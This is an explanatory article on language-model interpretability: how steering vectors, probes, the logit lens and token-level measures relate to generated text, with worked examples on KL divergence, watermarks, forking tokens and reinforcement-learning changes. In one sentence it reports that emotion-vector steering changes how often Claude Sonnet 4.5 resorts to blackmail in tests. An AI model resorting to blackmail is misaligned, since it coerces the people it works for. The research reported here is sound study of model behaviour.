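# How Internal Representations Relate to Generated Text in Language Models

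## How internal states become text, and what each measurement sees

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes a vector of numbers at every layer for every position in the text. These vectors are its internal states, which researchers can record or alter while the model runs. Both practices rely on the observation that many concepts, such as a topic, a sentiment or a tendency to refuse, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of states.

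Two ways of checking the effect of changing an internal state often disagree. The change may have almost no effect on the model's next-token probabilities, yet lead to a plainly different paragraph when the model writes one.

In an early example, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), researchers pushed GPT-2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, towards the topic of weddings. They subtracted the model's internal states for a blank space from its states for the word "weddings" and added the difference to its states for other texts. On web sentences unrelated to weddings, the altered model predicted the next token about as well as before. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, was 0.994 times the original. The token that gained most was "bride", but even where it did come next, its average probability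 rose only from about 0.13% to about 0.65%. Yet when the researchers let the model write, over 90% of completions contained wedding words, against about 2% without the change.

This example illustrates the kind of gap at issue but is little guide to its size, because the figures come from different setups. The token probabilities are averages over web documents with the vector added at layer 16, while the completions continue a single prompt ("I went up to my friend and said") with the vector added at its most effective layer, around layer 6. At each step, sampling chose only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability, so a token at 0.65% would rarely be included. Wedding words must therefore have been among the most likely tokens at some point in most of those completions, whatever their average probability over web documents.

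A similar pattern appears within single texts. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier for identifying which of several vectors was active when a model wrote a passage. Its accuracy was barely above chance on the earliest tokens, but on later tokens it came close to that of a majority vote over the whole passage.

### From a state to a token, and back again

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out the standard generation loop. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and a lookup table gives each one a starting vector. Each layer then reads the vector at a position, takes in information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and adds its result to what is already there:

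$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + (\text{output of layer } \ell \text{ at position } t)$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, information added at layer 6 can still be there at layer 40, unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer comes the final prediction step. The model rescales the state to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

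$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

The program running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process. This step discards a lot of information, because it reduces a state of thousands of numbers to a single token. The token's probability isn't added to the text either, so the model continues from a token drawn at 0.65% exactly as it would if the probability had been 99%.

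A model's internal states can influence later tokens through the text it writes and through the key-value cache. At every layer, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the state at each position, and the program stores them to avoid computing them again. When the model generates a later token, attention compares the new position with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. In an unmodified model, the text fully determines the cache, so processing the text again would reproduce it. But if someone has altered a state, the cache may hold traces of that intervention even when the text is unchanged.

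### Concept directions and steering

The usual recipe for finding a concept direction compares two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs such as a factual and a hallucinated answer, took the difference between the two states in each pair, and averaged:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right)$$

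Here $x_i^{+}$ is the example that has the property, $x_i^{-}$ is its partner without it, and both states come from the same layer. The average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages, hence the name "difference of means". Steering then adds a multiple of this vector while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the concept and a negative one weaken it. Rimsky and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues added theirs only at the first few positions of the prompt, so it could affect the completion only through attention.

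The formula doesn't specify which states to average. For a multiple-choice question, the obvious choice is the state at the answer letter, but an essay has no equivalent token. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers three options: the position just before the response begins, the last token of the response, and an average over all of its tokens. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They averaged the states from the fiftieth token of each story onwards and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. They also removed the components that explained half of the variance in emotionally neutral text. Their "sad" direction therefore captures how sadness differs from the other emotions. Contrasting sad stories with only cheerful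 ones would have given a different "sad" vector.

Averaging the differences also hides disagreement among the pairs. Braun tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed the same way, and when the states with and without the behaviour were well separated along the direction. Some concepts meet these conditions better than others, but the formula returns a vector for all of them.

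### The ladder of measurements

We can measure the effect of steering at several points between the altered state and the finished paragraph. The lowest-level measurement is the projection of a state on the direction, $\langle h, \hat v\rangle$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. For a fixed text, layer and position, it gives the amount of the concept present. Adding $\alpha v$ raises the projection at the point of steering by $\alpha$ times the length of $v$, so the result there is known in advance. Projections at later layers or positions are more informative, but no projection can establish that the rest of the network uses the quantity.

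A trained probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from the state. It usually predicts better than the raw projection because its weights correct for noise, but this correction also makes it a doubtful guide to causes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a standard linear probe has the weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary within each class. Suppose a state has two coordinates whose noise has a correlation of 0.9, and the concept moves the first by 1 but doesn't change the second. The best probe then gives them weights in the ratio 1 to −0.9, using the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. These weights predict the label well, but using them as a steering vector would also move the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

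Directions that predict an outcome can fail to change it when used to steer a model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction to increase correct answers, including a probe's weights and the difference of means. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small.

The logit lens applies the final prediction step to a state from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Multiplying a direction by $W_U$ scores tokens in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues used this to check their emotion vectors. The vector for "desperate" favoured "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the one for "sad" favoured "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

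By construction the lens leaves out everything the skipped layers would have done. That can be most of the effect. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) examines a vector trained to help a Llama 3 model tell human from machine-written text. The vector's match with each token was a poor predictor of how that token's logit changed when the full model ran, and the corresponding lists of fifty top tokens had no member in common. (The J-lens, a newer readout, replaces the shortcut with a state's average causal effect on later outputs.)

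The next-token probability is computed by running the whole network, so it is exact, but only for one position after one fixed text. It can miss a topic's effect because a topic has many words, and a paragraph about a wedding may well open with "The", which the topic does not make more likely. The probability also depends on the steering strength. In a simplified setting that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) treats mathematically, tokens unrelated to the concept begin to lose probability while related ones are still gaining it.

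Many experiments narrow the question to two answers and record the difference between their logits. From the softmax formula,

$$z_A - z_B = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

so the difference is the log-odds of A against B, and anything that raises or lowers both equally drops out. Sofroniew and colleagues measured preferences this way. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between activities labelled (A) and (B), for 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared the two logits after an opening bracket. This is cheap and precise, and it fixes both the question and the form of the answer. It gives no hint of whether the model would have answered with a letter at all if left to itself.

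A test that always pairs the same letters with the same answers cannot show whether steering acts on the letter or its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from questions about social norms on which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". With those pairings, steering moved the score margin towards the intended answer by 4.63. They then reassigned the letters in the five other possible ways. The margin between the old letters still moved by 3.00 to 4.13, while the margin between the meanings moved by anything from −0.97 to 2.18. On another dataset, of judgements about everyday actions, steering followed the meaning instead.

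For longer answers, researchers score a whole response that they supply themselves. Gao and colleagues use the mean log-likelihood per token,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_K}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens in the response and $q_j$ is the probability the model gives to the $j$-th of them, after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of minus this number, so the steady 0.994 in the wedding experiment is a reading of this kind. Every token follows a prescribed text. If the steered model would have left that text at the third word, the score carries on at the fourth as though it had not. The averaging blurs things further. Where one token in a forty-token answer loses 4 nats of log-probability and the rest stay put, the mean falls by 0.1.

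In the least constrained measurement, researchers have the model generate many texts and score them with a word list, a classifier or a judge model (a second language model used as a grader). Only the prompt and the sampling settings are fixed, so the tokens already written and the cache can both influence later text. The scores vary randomly between samples and don't show where in the text a change began. They also capture only what their designers thought to look for. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes steering meant to change grammatical tense and aspect. When the task was to write a random sentence, successful steering sometimes changed the topic completely, and none of the four main metrics detected this.

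### What counts as a small change

Whether the gap looks surprising depends on the units used to measure the internal change and the change in text. The internal change is most commonly compared with the length (norm) of the residual stream, and by that measure steering is often substantial. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports steering strengths of 3, 6 and 12 in both directions at a layer where the median norm was 12.1, so the strengths were roughly a quarter, half and all of the length of a typical state. The behaviour under study occurred in 40% of responses without steering, and steering moved that rate as low as 0% and as high as 86%. Turner and colleagues made completions angrier with a vector nearly ten times as long as the state it was added to, and estimated that about 90% of the resulting stream came from the vector.

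A push can be a modest share of a state's norm and still lie far outside the normal range along its own direction. States in GPT-2-XL have 1,600 dimensions. If the norm were spread evenly over all of them, the typical component along any one direction would be a fortieth of the norm, and a push of 10% of the norm would be four times that. Real states are far less even, so researchers have to measure the spread along each direction and express the push in standard deviations. Partly for this reason, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks both the distance along the direction in standard deviations and the total size of the change.

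At the output, the main choice is between measuring probability and log-odds. The probability of "bride" rises fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, but the line would look flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. In log-odds the rise is a shift of 1.63, and the same shift would change the probability by a very different amount from other starting points.

| Probability before | Probability after a shift of 1.63 in log-odds |
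|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.65% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 84% |

KL divergence, which compares two whole distributions, is weighted towards common tokens in the same way. If only the probability of "bride" rose and every other token's probability fell in proportion, the divergence would be about 0.005 nats. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses average KL divergence on neutral sentences to make different directions comparable. Neutral sentences give a wedding vector the least to act on, and the paper warns that equal divergence on them need not mean equal disruption on the task itself.

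A larger divergence also does not mean a larger change in the text. Turner and colleagues compared their anger vector with random vectors of the same length and found that the random ones shifted the next-token distribution more but left the character of the completions largely unchanged. This comparison is only suggestive, because they matched the lengths at a tenth of the strength they used to produce angry text.

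A change that looks slight at one token can look large in a completion. Researchers have four main explanations, and more than one may be true. First, small shifts may add up over many tokens. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Second, a few decisive tokens may account for most of the difference. For example, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) recovers a substantial part of a steering vector's gain in accuracy by adding a single token to the prompt. Third, the shift may be enough to produce a choice the model was already close to making, which could explain why steering with emotion vectors changes how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorts to blackmail in tests. Fourth, token-level readouts may miss the change, because a state can contain information that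 affects later text without yet making any particular next word more likely.

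## The view that small effects add up over many tokens

The simplest explanation is that small effects add up over many tokens. In a 300-token completion, a small shift has 300 chances to affect the text, and a token-level readout measures only one of them. This explanation doesn't require special tokens or hidden information in the state. If it is right, single-token effects can be measured accurately and still look negligible because they haven't been summed over the completion.

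### The chain rule

KL divergence gives the claim an exact form. Let $P$ be the ordinary model and $Q$ the same model with steering. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of a completion. Each model's probability for the whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given everything before it:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Dividing by the same product for $P$ and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

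$$\log\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The KL divergence between the two distributions over completions is the average of the left-hand side over texts that the steered model writes. To average the term for position $t$, first hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one. By definition, this gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Then average over the earlier tokens. The result is the chain rule:

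$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q}\Big[ D\big(Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The derivation doesn't assume that tokens are independent. It also covers texts of different lengths, as long as the end-of-text marker counts as a token. No term can be negative, so a divergence at one position never cancels a divergence at another.

The averages on the right are taken over text that the steered model wrote. Web documents, like those in the wedding experiment's perplexity test, have different contexts, so multiplying a per-token average measured on them by the length of a completion doesn't give the divergence between completions.

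### One word in 300 tokens

Suppose a concept has a single word, with probability 0.001 at every token before a shift and 0.004 after it, regardless of the preceding text. If all other tokens give up probability in proportion, the divergence at each step is

$$0.004 \log\frac{0.004}{0.001} + 0.996 \log\frac{0.996}{0.999} \approx 0.00255 \text{ nats}$$

A completion of $T$ tokens contains the word at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^T$. For 300 tokens this is 26% before the shift and 70% after it.

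| Tokens in the completion | Share with the word, before | Share with the word, after | Summed divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.00255 |
| 30 | 3% | 11% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 0.25 |
| 300 | 26% | 70% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 98% | 2.55 |

The difference between the two shares is largest at about 460 tokens. It then shrinks, even though the summed divergence keeps growing, because almost every completion eventually contains the word with or without the shift.

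Completions make the shift easier to see, but they don't contain more evidence per token. To separate the two shares by two standard errors, a researcher would need from each model either eight or nine 300-token completions, about 2,500 tokens in total, or about 2,200 tokens sampled singly. On this view, the two kinds of measurement give different results mostly because they cover different amounts of text.

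The example assumes that the program samples from the full distribution. Under greedy decoding, a word with a probability of 0.4% never appears, and the restricted sampling in the wedding experiment would almost always exclude it too. Having many chances to sample a rare word is therefore not enough to explain that experiment's result.

### When tokens depend on one another

A text that has mentioned a wedding once is more likely to mention it again, because the model predicts each token from everything before it. Suppose that in both models a first mention raises the word's probability to 0.02 at every later token. The shares in the table stay the same, since they depend only on whether a first mention occurs. But the average number of mentions in a 300-token completion rises from 0.3 to 1.1 in the model without the shift, and from 1.2 to 3.2 in the model with it.

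The summed divergence, however, falls from 0.77 to 0.45 nats. Once the word is on the page, the two models make the same predictions, so later positions add nothing. Completions can thus look more different to a reader while the token-level divergences add up to less. (How much of an effect really travels through the written text is a separate dispute.)

A first mention can also make later ones less likely. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked two of Anthropic's Claude models to write two lines of text and choose one of four fruits in each. Neither model chose the same fruit twice.

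An average probability also doesn't show how much it varies across prompts. For example, a word might be possible in only one prompt out of ten, with a per-token probability there of 0.01 before the shift and 0.04 after it. Averaged over all prompts, the probabilities are again 0.001 and 0.004, and the summed divergence is 0.78 nats, almost the same as before. But the share of 300-token completions containing the word rises only from 9.5% to 10%, because nearly every completion that could contain it already did. The shift instead makes those completions use the word about twelve times rather than three.

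Correlation also reduces what a researcher gains by averaging. Suppose we score every token for a concept and average the scores. With $T$ independent scores, the noise in the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as precise as one based on

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. With $\rho = 0.05$, 300 tokens are worth about 19, and no text, however long, is worth more than 20. Correlations that fade with distance are less damaging, because distant parts of the text still add nearly independent evidence.

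### Watermarks

Text watermarking demonstrates accumulation clearly because its designers know exactly what they changed at each token. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) seed a random number generator with the previous token and use it to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, without regard to meaning. They then add a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token before sampling.

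A detector that can regenerate the lists counts the green tokens in a text and compares the count with chance:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ the length of the text and $\gamma$ the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. The result is how many standard deviations the green count is above the average for unmarked text.

Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary and 60% of the tokens in a marked text are green, so that $z = 0.2\sqrt{T}$. In 25 tokens, the detector finds 15 green ones where it expects 12.5. Then $z$ is 1, which unmarked text reaches about one time in six. In 400 tokens, it finds 240 where it expects 200, and $z$ is 4, which unmarked text reaches about three times in 100,000. For a detector that knows the lists, the divergence is 0.02 nats per token at both lengths, but the total grows from 0.5 to 8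 nats.

If green tokens start with half the probability, a 60% hit rate requires a $\delta$ of only about 0.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested stronger settings. At $\delta = 2$, which multiplies the odds of a green token by 7.4, about 80% of the tokens were green in 200-token texts from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. With a threshold of $z = 4$, the detector caught 98.4% of these texts, compared with 77% at $\delta = 1$. A 7.4-fold change in odds is not small by the standards of a token-level readout. Readers may overlook it because the green list is random, so the extra green words don't share a topic or tone.

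The watermark also fails where the next token is nearly certain. In one example, the model reproduced a news article it had apparently memorised. The marked and unmarked outputs were almost identical, and $z$ was −1.13. Repetition can also inflate $z$. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a text that repeats the name ten times scores ten hits, although the colour was assigned only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. Even then, the colours may not be independent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the $z$-test produces more false alarms than theory predicts, and that an exact test is valid only if the scheme colours each token independently.

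Watermarks are now in wide use. Google has applied SynthID-Text to Gemini's output since 2024, and Anthropic announced a version for new Claude models in August 2026. Desyatirikov notes that by 8 November, Anthropic also listed two earlier models as watermarked. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, using a mode that does not change the next-token probabilities. The secret key affects only the random draw, so a single response has the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

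On 500 prompts, watermarked prose differed from ordinary prose no more than two ordinary runs with different random seeds differed from each other. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with the key caught 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, the detector was barely better than chance. Most of the code samples were short and left little room for choice, and between a quarter and a third were identical with and without the watermark.

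In a single response, evidence grows with every token only for an observer who has the key, because without it there is no divergence to accumulate. To a lesser extent, the same is true of concepts, since a researcher who counts the wrong words can read a lot of text without finding the effect.

Watermarks show that small biases can add up over many tokens, but they do not alter concepts in the model's internal states. The 2023 scheme biases logits, and SynthID-Text, in the tested mode, biases only the random draw. Changing the list of favoured tokens with the context also keeps the choices from the list fairly independent of each other. A steering vector instead pushes in the same direction each time, even where none of the words it favours would fit.

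### Information spread over generated tokens

Applying the argument to concepts requires evidence about internal states. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) tests whether a single token position is enough to recover what a model represents as it writes. The researchers prompted Qwen3-14B, an open model, to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, and recorded the final-layer states at 128 generated tokens per caption. They also ran the images through a vision model and measured whether captions with similar states in the language model had images that were similar in the vision model. Their agreement score is 1 when the two models organise the examples identically and about 0 when there is no relation between the two.

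Averaging the states over all generated tokens gave a score of 0.41. The best single position scored 0.29, even though the researchers picked it after seeing the results. Averaging over the tokens of the prompt gave only 0.18, no better than the best individual prompt tokens. One likely reason is that early prompt tokens cannot attend to later ones, so their states lack information about much of the caption.

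Averaging also helps with material other than images. Wang and colleagues also tested maths problems and graduate-level science questions, using worked solutions as the reference, and protein names, using protein structures as the reference. In each case they averaged the states separately over the first, middle and final thirds of the text. A mixture of the three averages matched the reference better than any one of them alone. Averaging over layers brought no such gain.

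They attribute this to different tokens carrying complementary information. When they shuffled the captions and images, the advantage of the average disappeared, so averaging doesn't inflate the score by itself. But the advantage could still come from ordinary noise reduction, which also requires a real signal to recover. Descriptions of different regions of the same image provide better support for their explanation. Combining the states from those descriptions worked better than using any one of them, as we would expect if each contained something the others lacked.

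The averaged generated states recovered, on average, 12% of the ten images closest to a given image according to the vision model, a modest gain over the 8% recovered by the averaged prompt states. Wang and colleagues measured how well states match a reference, and their results show that one position gives an incomplete picture of the internal state. They did not alter a concept and observe how the text changed, so the results don't show that many small causal effects add up to a large one.

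In a second study, *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or fits common knowledge. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from the models' internal states at the input sentence and, separately, at the output. Across models, tasks and prompt formats, probe accuracy at the output had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the accuracy of the models' answers, compared with −0.15 for probe accuracy at the input sentence.

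The contrast is less stark for individual questions. On the common-knowledge task, the correlations were 0.70 for output tokens and 0.29 for input tokens, and on grammar they were 0.56 and 0.37. Part of the advantage for output tokens may also arise because the state at an answer token has that answer as its input. The match between probe and answer was closest in the early layers, where the fewest layers have mixed in other information.

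Waldis and colleagues also intervened on attention. Accuracy fell by 4 points when they stopped the input sentence from attending to the instruction, and by 58 points when they stopped all later tokens from attending to it. In the second case, probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input and 3 at the output. They acknowledge that some of the 58-point drop may reflect models losing access to the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". Even so, measuring only the states at the input could miss much of what an instruction does.

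This fits the idea that influences act at the positions where a model is writing, and a longer completion has more of those positions. But effects could not accumulate over a completion in the study, because each answer was a single token.

### What a large sum leaves open

The summed divergence limits how much any feature of the text can change. For a property that each completion either has or lacks, Pinsker's inequality says that

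$$|\text{share after} - \text{share before}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, P)}$$

In the 300-token example, the limit is 62 percentage points and the actual change is 44. A small sum rules out a large change in the share of completions with a given concept. If the sum were 0.02 nats, the share of completions with any given property could change by at most 10 points.

A large sum makes such a change possible but does not guarantee it. The steered model may instead have switched between synonyms, changed its punctuation or moved to a topic that nobody was scoring. In the example where the word was confined to one prompt in ten, the sum was nearly the same as in the original example, but the share with the word rose by half a point. The random vectors in Turner and colleagues' anger experiment also had little visible effect, despite their larger divergence.

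The chain rule holds however the effect is spread across tokens, so the sum also can't distinguish a gradual build-up from a few decisive tokens. Three hundred steps of 0.00255 nats add up to 0.77 nats. A single choice whose probability rises from 20% to 77.5% gives the same total if the other 299 steps are unchanged. Changes after reinforcement learning, for instance, appear to be concentrated in a small share of tokens.

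Measuring the divergence at every position can help distinguish a gradual build-up, which gives a steady slope, from a decisive token, which gives a sudden step. Researchers have to look at completions one at a time, because if the decisive tokens fall at different places in different completions, averaging the curves also produces a slope.

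## The view that a few decisive tokens carry the difference

A story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will continue differently from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship". If steering changed only that last word, an unmodified model could write the rest and the story would still be set in space. On this view, a few tokens account for the difference steering makes, and the model could just as well have written most of the others without it. A readout at a typical token finds almost nothing because steering has almost no effect there.

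### Forking tokens

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses the Billy example to introduce the forking-token hypothesis, which is that replacing a single token with another plausible one can greatly change the outcome of the text that follows.

They tested this on GPT-3.5 by resampling. The model first wrote one answer to a question, called the base path. At each position, the researchers took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, inserted each in turn and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answer from every completion. Weighting the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them gives the outcome distribution at position $t$:

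$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the base path up to that position and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$. If a token on the base path decides the answer, $o_t$ jumps just after it. To find such jumps, the researchers measured how far $o_t$ had moved from its starting point and fitted straight segments to the curve. They counted a fork when the odds in favour of at least one break exceeded nine to one.

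Resampling one base path took about a million tokens, so the study covered only 30 questions for each of seven tasks. At least one break appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 27% to 43% of answers on four sets of maths and knowledge questions. The share was 7% for short stories and zero for a task about tracking coin flips.

Some forks were easy to understand. In a question about an actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at spaces and punctuation marks. In one word problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it didn't. But a jump can also occur when the model is simply writing down its answer. In a physics question, the jump came at the "9" of "9.8 m/s²",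 one of the answer options.

Small chances of a fork can also add up over a text. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a model writes a whole answer without picking an alternative token that would substantially change the outcome. It averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. In most cases the cumulative risk of picking such a token rose slowly, with sharp increases at a few tokens. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of changing the outcome, only 22% of texts will avoid a change.

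With 30 samples, an outcome whose true share is 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so some apparent jumps are noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two open models of 8 billion parameters, with 200 samples per alternative and 1,000 for two of the questions. The disagreement between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise does. Most of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by occasional sharp jumps. The evidence for forks therefore holds up with more samples, though these tests covered only multiple-choice questions with fairly short reasoning.

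### Tokens that trigger failure

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for forks that cost a model the right answer. They collected 1,610 maths solutions from seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. At each position, they generated 64 continuations and recorded the share that reached the correct answer, which estimates the success probability. A token counts as a cliff if this share falls by more than

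$$0.1 + 1.645 \cdot \text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the shares before and after the token. They found 709 cliffs in 358 of the solutions.

The researchers then took incorrect solutions with a cliff and restarted them either just before or just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of new attempts succeeded when they started before the cliff, compared with 23% after it. These were fresh samples, so noise in the original search can't explain the gap. However, about a third of the solutions with a cliff still ended correctly, in one case because the model wrote "But wait" and redid its arithmetic.

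Many of the 709 cliffs are probably due to chance. For Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs occurred at tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99%, which Ko and colleagues call deterministic. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by the token's probability. Choosing a token with a probability above 99% can therefore lower the true success probability by less than one point, while a cliff requires an estimated fall of at least 18 points. If the true success probability stayed at 50%, estimates from 64 continuations per position would show a cliff by chance at about one position in 300.

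The evidence is stronger for tokens that were not the model's first choice. They made up 53% of the cliffs for Llama-3.1-8B but less than 5% of all the tokens it wrote. At those cliffs, an unlucky draw could have sent the solution the wrong way.

### Where a trained model departs from its base

The existence of forks doesn't show that a change inside a model affects its text through them. The most detailed evidence on whether it does comes from reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to solve maths problems. One was trained with SimpleRL, which kept it close to the original, and the other with DAPO, which allowed larger changes.

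The team had the trained models solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. At every position, they compared the next-token distributions of the base model, $P$, and the trained model, $Q$, given the same preceding text. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Even where the models clearly differed, the trained model's most probable token was usually among the base model's three most probable tokens.

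To test whether these positions mattered, the team wrote solutions with both models at once, a procedure they call cross-sampling:

1. Both models compute their distributions for the next token.
2. If the divergence is below a fixed threshold, the program draws the token from the base model. Otherwise it draws from the trained model.
3. After a set number of draws from the trained model, the base model finishes the solution alone.

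The reverse test swaps the two models' roles. The table shows how many tokens had to change for the mixture to match the accuracy of the model supplying the substitutions. The count excludes draws that left the token unchanged.

| Problems | Training method | Substituted tokens come from | Tokens changed per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
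| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | under 4% |
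| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens per solution raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's. The gain is equivalent to about three of the 30 problems, although the accuracies are averages over 32 attempts at each problem. Putting 31 of the base model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's solutions was enough to remove the benefit of training. The larger gains from DAPO required 230 or more substitutions, which is a large number but a small proportion of a long solution.

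Part of this result follows from the method. If the program took every token from the trained model, the solution would be an ordinary sample from that model. By the chain rule, taking tokens from the other model where the two agree hardly changes the distribution over whole texts. The more informative finding is that the experiment reproduced the gain in accuracy without the small divergences below the threshold, which could have added up over a long solution.

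The study compares two sets of trained weights, not a model with and without steering. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour at some positions and leave it alone at others, whereas steering usually applies the same intervention at every position. Sparse changes also aren't typical of training in general. The study found substantial divergence at many more positions in a version of the same base model trained to imitate example solutions.

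If steering did produce such sparse changes, average measurements would hide them. Suppose 15 positions in 1,000 have a divergence of 0.4 and the rest have none. The mean is 0.006 and the median is zero. In a choice between two tokens, a divergence of 0.4 can raise one token's probability from 9% to 91%. A divergence of 0.006 at every position would give the same mean, but the corresponding rise at each would be only from about 44.5% to 55.5%. A readout at one randomly chosen position would miss the sparse changes 98.5% of the time.

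### Steering that acts on the opening token

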